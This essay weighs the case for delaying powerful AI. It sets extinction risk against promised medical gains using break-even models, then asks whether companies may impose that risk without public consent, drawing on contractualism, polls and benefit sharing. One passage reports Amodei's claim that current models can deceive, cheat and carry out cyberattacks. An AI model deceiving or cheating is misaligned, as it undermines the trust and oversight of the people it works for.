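If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom now summarises the older paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely. His new paper doesn't retract this, because it leaves the interests of future people to later work.

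Waiting for millions of years would be foolish in practice, because something else could destroy civilisation first. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for the risk from disasters unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If safe superintelligence would end those dangers, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is less than a seventh of the threshold when only living people count. Carlsmith warns that AI may raise the 0.1% during a slowdown, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

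Jones's result seems to contradict Bostrom's. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, with γ at 2. But if AI also doubled lifespans, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live twice as long and more people would be alive at any one time.

The contradiction arises because Jones compares building AI now with never building it. Under that comparison, later generations miss out on longer lives whether humanity goes extinct or never builds AI. If humanity could build safer AI 50 years later, nearly all of those generations would still get the longer lives. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for building AI eventually but weakens the case for building it soon.

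### If the promises are uncertain

These break-even risks all assume that AI will slow ageing if it passes its tests and harms nobody. Suppose instead that, if there is no catastrophe, AI delivers the longer life with probability q and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. In the example with 115 years of remaining life, building AI now then gives people an average of (1 − p) × (40 + 75q) years.

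| Chance that AI delivers the longer life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 16% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, building AI now is better than never building it as long as the promised benefits have at least an 18% chance of arriving. That is a low threshold, but the calculation treats the benefits and the danger as independent, while Jones, like Nielsen, thinks they rise together.

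Suppose weak AI neither lengthens lives nor kills anyone, so that the whole 25% risk comes from cases in which AI turns out to be powerful. The risk in those cases must be below 65% for the gamble to be worthwhile, so AI must have at least a 38% chance (25/65) of turning out to be powerful. That threshold has more than doubled, although the estimate of the overall risk is unchanged.

Jones's own model is much more demanding. With 10% growth, a society would have to be about 79% sure that AI would double lifespans before accepting a 25% risk if γ is 2, and 92% sure if γ is 3. Amodei says the details of his medical predictions are almost certainly wrong, so it would be hard to claim that much confidence in the boldest of them, the doubling of lifespans.

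### If the risk estimate is unreliable

For a single decision between building AI now and never building it, only the average estimate of the risk, p, matters. Someone who is sure that the risk is 25% should make the same choice as someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 10% and a 20% chance that it is 85%. Both can expect about 86 years from building AI at once.

But the unsure person could benefit from waiting. If a year of perfect tests would reveal the true risk, she could build AI if the risk was 10% and refuse if it was 85%. Her average would be about 91 years (0.8 × 0.9 × 115 + 0.2 × 40), or about 90 after subtracting the deaths during the wait. The tests would therefore gain her about four years even if they did nothing to make AI safer.

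Real tests are far from perfect. Bostrom models a weaker kind, in which an AI with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. Repeating these tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He still finds that deciding when to launch based on the results is better than fixing a date in advance. But he points out that this helps only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

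The risk estimate could also be much too high, which would weaken the case for delay. By the 0.75-point rule, a year of research has to remove 3% of a 25% risk, 15% of a 5% risk, or 75% of a 1% risk to justify delay. Carlsmith criticises advocates of slowing down who talk as though delay were worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast research would reduce it. Counting future people lowers the 75% requirement to about 10%, so the criticism is strongest against those who care mainly about people alive today.

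### Amodei's 25% and his extra year or two

Amodei's 25% can be read, at most, as entirely a chance of extinction. On that reading, it is below the break-even risk of 65% in the simple sum and just below Jones's cut-off of 29% for wealth and doubled lifespans together, but far above his cut-off of 4.9% for wealth alone with γ at 2. So the now-or-never comparison supports Amodei only if the medical promise is very likely to come true or extra money keeps its value unusually well.

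Amodei doesn't consider that the right comparison, because developers can change the size of the risk. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce it.

If he is right, waiting would save far more lives than it would lose. A two-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 1.5% of people, or 124 million, even if AI would have saved everyone who died in that time. Halving a 25% risk would save an expected 12.5% of people, or about a billion. The delay would still be worthwhile if two years of research lowered the risk only from 25% to 23.5%.

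Bostrom's formula gives the best length of delay for a starting risk of 25%. The middle column of delays uses the actual death rate instead of his. The last column includes future generations, using Carlsmith's estimate of a 0.1% yearly risk from other disasters and assuming that safe AI would eliminate that risk.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay with Bostrom's death rate | With the actual death rate | Counting future generations |
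|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 101 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 13.5 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |

The figures for the longest delays are the least reliable, because people now alive will die faster as they age and nobody can expect research to advance at a steady pace for a century. But waiting at least a year comes out better in all three columns for any rate of progress that could fairly be said to "greatly reduce" the risk. If research halves the risk each year, even Bostrom's version, which counts only living people and exaggerates how fast they die, supports a delay slightly longer than the one Amodei hopes for.

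Like Bostrom, Amodei expects fast progress because he thinks safety research becomes more productive as the systems get closer to the dangerous ones. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

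That is plausible but unmeasured. Amodei has estimated the risk, but not how much an extra year would reduce it. If safety research removed only 1% of the risk a year, a two-year delay would lower a 25% risk to about 24.5%. For people now alive, the deaths during the delay would outweigh that gain.

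## May a company make this choice for everyone else?

Even if the expected benefits and risks favour going ahead with powerful AI over building it more slowly or not at all, a developer that does so is choosing for about 8.2 billion people and has asked almost none of them. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation's expected benefits outweigh its risks, and the patient may refuse for a poor reason or for none at all.

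### A surgeon with shares in the hospital

Nobody can escape the risk of extinction from AI by refusing to use it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would die along with the developers' customers. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, but an engineer who builds AI because he thinks the gamble is worthwhile risks everyone else's too.

Stuart Russell puts much of the blame on governments. He told a reporter that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is a "total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He thinks investors would immediately remove a chief executive who stopped alone, which would mean that the people best placed to refuse on everyone's behalf aren't free to do so.

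Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accuses the companies of "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Telling the public about the risks is only the first step towards getting its consent, as it is with a patient, so this reply would answer a charge of concealment better than it answers Coxon's.

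Developers who judge this gamble worth taking also stand to profit from it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His former colleagues still stand to gain from a higher valuation. Samuel Marks, who still works there, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead, as City AM reported. Developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have a strong motive to avoid one. But success would bring them far more money and fame than it would bring most people, who face the same risk of death. Their opinion that the gamble is worth taking is therefore weak evidence that it is worth taking for everyone else.

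In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against dangerous AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The short statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are separate, so the ban would stay even if every expert thought superintelligence safe, as long as the public didn't want it. The statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how strong its support must be.

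Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. It might be both, but that wouldn't settle whether a company is entitled to go ahead without one.

### Adding up gains, or answering each person

Consequentialists judge an act by how good its results are likely to be for everyone combined. They consider consent useful because people usually know their own interests, but they think a large enough total gain can justify acting without it.

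This way of thinking doesn't automatically favour the developers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the greatest total well-being. If extra wealth loses its value fairly slowly as people get richer, the planner would give up 70% or more of everyone's yearly consumption to reduce a 10% risk of extinction to zero. If it loses value faster, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe.

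Adding up the gains requires judgments on which reasonable people disagree. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) lists three: how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and how much the distant future counts. In Charles Jones's model of AI and growth, changing the assumption about how fast extra money loses its value cut the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%. People differ on this, since some buy lottery tickets and others buy extra insurance. A company that acts on its own answers imposes both the risk and its own attitude to risk on everyone else.

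The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. His theory, contractualism, counts only personal reasons for rejecting a rule, as *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains. People may object because of what a rule would do to them, but they can't pool their complaints. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks rescuers must free the technician at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

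*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to AI and argues that developers should be able to justify an AI's goals and standards to each person with a stake in them. This doesn't give each person a veto, because only reasonable objections count. Hating computers, for example, isn't a reasonable ground for objecting to AI if the alternative would cost another person his life.

### A healthy woman and a dying man

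Suppose that, without AI, a healthy woman of 20 would live to 80 and a man of 50 would die of a disease in a year. Suppose also that AI will either kill everyone at once or cure the main diseases, in which case both would live to 90. The risk that it kills everyone is 10% if developers go ahead now, and 5% if they spend two more years on research first.

| Choice | Woman's expected years | Man's expected years |
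|---|---|---|
| Never build AI | 60 | 1 |
| Build it now, with a 25% risk | 52.5 | 30 |
| Build it now, with a 10% risk | 63 | 36 |
| Build it in two years, with a 5% risk | 66.6 | 1 |

Compared with never building AI, the man gains on average at any risk below 97.5%, while the woman gains only if the risk is below about 14%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could be above or below her limit, and Dario Amodei's 25% is well above it if all of it means extinction. If AI also doubled lifespans to 150, her limit would rise to 54%, so whether she gains depends mostly on the boldest medical promise.

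Their interests conflict most sharply over the two-year delay. With the delay, the man would lose 35 expected years and the woman would gain 3.6. About one person in 66 would die during that time. If the other 65 were all like her, they would gain 234 years in total, against the 35 he would lose, so someone who adds up the gains and losses would wait.

A contractualist weighs each person's objection separately, so she can't add the 65 small gains together. She compares the man's 35 years with one woman's 3.6, and his objection is stronger. Contractualism would then favour speed, although some people use it to argue against AI developers.

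But contractualists disagree about when to measure an objection. The figures above are calculated beforehand, when everyone has only a chance of living or dying. Some contractualists look instead at what people would actually lose if things went badly. A catastrophe from building now would take at least 60 years from the woman, while waiting would take at most 39 from the man, so on this view she has the stronger objection.

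Most people would also see a difference in kind between the man's claim to be saved and the woman's claim not to be killed. Since 2018 American law has let some dying patients risk their own lives on drugs that regulators haven't yet approved, but it gives them no right to make healthy people take those drugs too. If the man could take the risk of AI without exposing anyone else, hardly anyone would be entitled to stop him.

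### What people say about the trade

In polls of Americans on AI's benefits and risks, pessimists usually outnumber optimists. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% rated AI's risks for society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. In an early 2026 NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

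Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly 40% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which probably explains much of why its figure is lower.

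Those questions are about AI in general, and someone who dislikes chatbots in schools might still accept a small risk for a cure. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians asked about a trade much closer to the developers' bargain. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). In Bostrom's simple calculation, the break-even risk for adding 20 years to a remaining 40 is 33%, so half of the respondents rejected a risk far below break-even.

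In the same survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay if it cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. At today's death rate, about 7% of people would die during the ten years, while the lower risk would save 4.5% on average. The delay would therefore leave people now alive worse off if AI would have saved everyone who died waiting. Respondents may support it anyway because they care about their grandchildren or doubt that the cures will come. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Some respondents may also be bad at judging small probabilities, since many people smoke even though they would refuse a 1% risk in a survey. Support for delay might be lower among those who expected it to deprive them of a cure.

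Many Americans see cures as a reason to build AI, but not a sufficient one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that 83% saw curing diseases as a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts. Only 58% saw ending "disease, aging, and death" as a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 64% thought developers should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable, or never.

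The institute takes a side in this debate. Respondents first read that many researchers think AI could go from expert to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed them. Almost a quarter called possible human extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI, so some of them probably misread the question. But ignorance of AI doesn't explain the opposition, since 79% of those who knew most about what AI can do counted extinction as a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

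The public is closer to Amodei's present position than to the signatories' ban. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% of respondents wanted American AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A developer that actually slowed down could claim some public support for continuing.

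### People who die waiting never consented either

Defenders of the developers can reply that delay is also imposed without consent. About 62 million people die every year, and none of them agreed to wait for a safer AI. Defenders can therefore ask why building AI should require everyone's permission if not building it requires no one's.

The question is fairly easy for a company, which wrongs nobody by declining to build something, just as OpenAI's founders wronged nobody before they founded it. It is much harder for a government that bans AI, because the government would be stopping someone willing to save lives, and it owes the people who die an explanation. Ambulances pose a similar problem, and most countries let them break the speed limit because minutes save lives, but don't let them drive through a crowd. Lawmakers decide how much extra danger pedestrians must bear, and they answer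 to both pedestrians and patients. An ambulance company that set its own limit would be acting wrongly even if the limit were sensible.

The reply is also weaker than it looks for people who are dying now. If a treatment takes almost eight years to go from discovery through trials, as in the earlier drug example, the man with a year to live will die whatever the developers do. A two-year delay would mostly hurt people who will be dying in the mid-2030s, and most of them don't know it yet. They face the risk of a catastrophe as well as a late cure, so many of them might choose to wait.

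### Universal consent would block every technology

This reply is correct. Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with them, and aeroplanes sometimes fall on houses. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the difficulty such risks pose for any theory built on a duty not to kill. Such a theory would allow terrible gambles if it forbade only acts that are certain to kill, but it would rule out plainly acceptable acts, such as driving to work, if it forbade every act with some risk of killing.

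One response is to treat a small enough risk as zero. *Absolutist AI* objects that this ignores how bad the outcome would be, since a small risk of killing one person is better than the same risk of killing a billion. A sensible rule would therefore allow less risk as the number of possible victims rose.

AI would fail even the lenient rule that people apply to cars. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. Roughly one American in 8,500 dies on the roads each year, so the risk from AI would be about 90 times as high. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another, and their insurers pay the victims. A handful of AI companies would impose this risk on everyone else, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The consent objection would be much weaker if developers could show that the risk was one in a million. At the risks they themselves estimate, the objection holds even without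 giving every person a veto.

### Governments have let them

The best of the three replies is that people in a democracy rarely consent to a hazard individually. They elect a government, which decides whether to license a power station, for example. AI companies work in the open, obey the law and have even asked for more laws. In July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing down risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

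The American government has also shown that it can step in, so in a sense it has chosen to allow the models it doesn't stop. In June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. According to Axios, Anthropic had to take both models offline, and Mythos later came back in a limited form with more safeguards.

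AI companies have made this choice without much of a procedure. The United States has no mandatory national rules for them, only a voluntary review that can give officials up to 30 days with a new model before its release. Axios attributes this partly to politics moving more slowly than AI. Congress is still considering several bills, including one that would permanently ban superintelligence, so the lack of a law doesn't mean it has given companies permission.

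The government's inaction also doesn't match what most Americans want. In October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. A government may reasonably overrule a poll, but a company can't cite the government's inaction as evidence of public support when most people want something else.

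Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, so even a clear American law would not provide consent from everyone else. City AM reported that the British politician Darren Jones has called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. A treaty would come much closer to consent than anything that exists today, though billions of people live under governments they didn't choose.

### Would sharing the gains make up for it?

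Developers could try to earn acceptance by sharing what they make. OpenAI bound itself to do so in 2019, when it capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their stake and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has pledged $25 billion but set no deadline. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they will choose who receives it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys, the Associated Press reported. This is more promising because a government would decide who gets the money, but Anthropic owes nothing until a legislature passes the tax.

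Sharing the benefits would not replace consent, just as paying a patient generously after operating on her against her will would not make the operation consensual. But sharing would make the risk easier to justify to each person, especially in poor countries. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as an American investor, and could reasonably object to a plan that gave the cures only to the investor. Amodei hopes that half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries, but Anthropic has not bound itself to deliver them.
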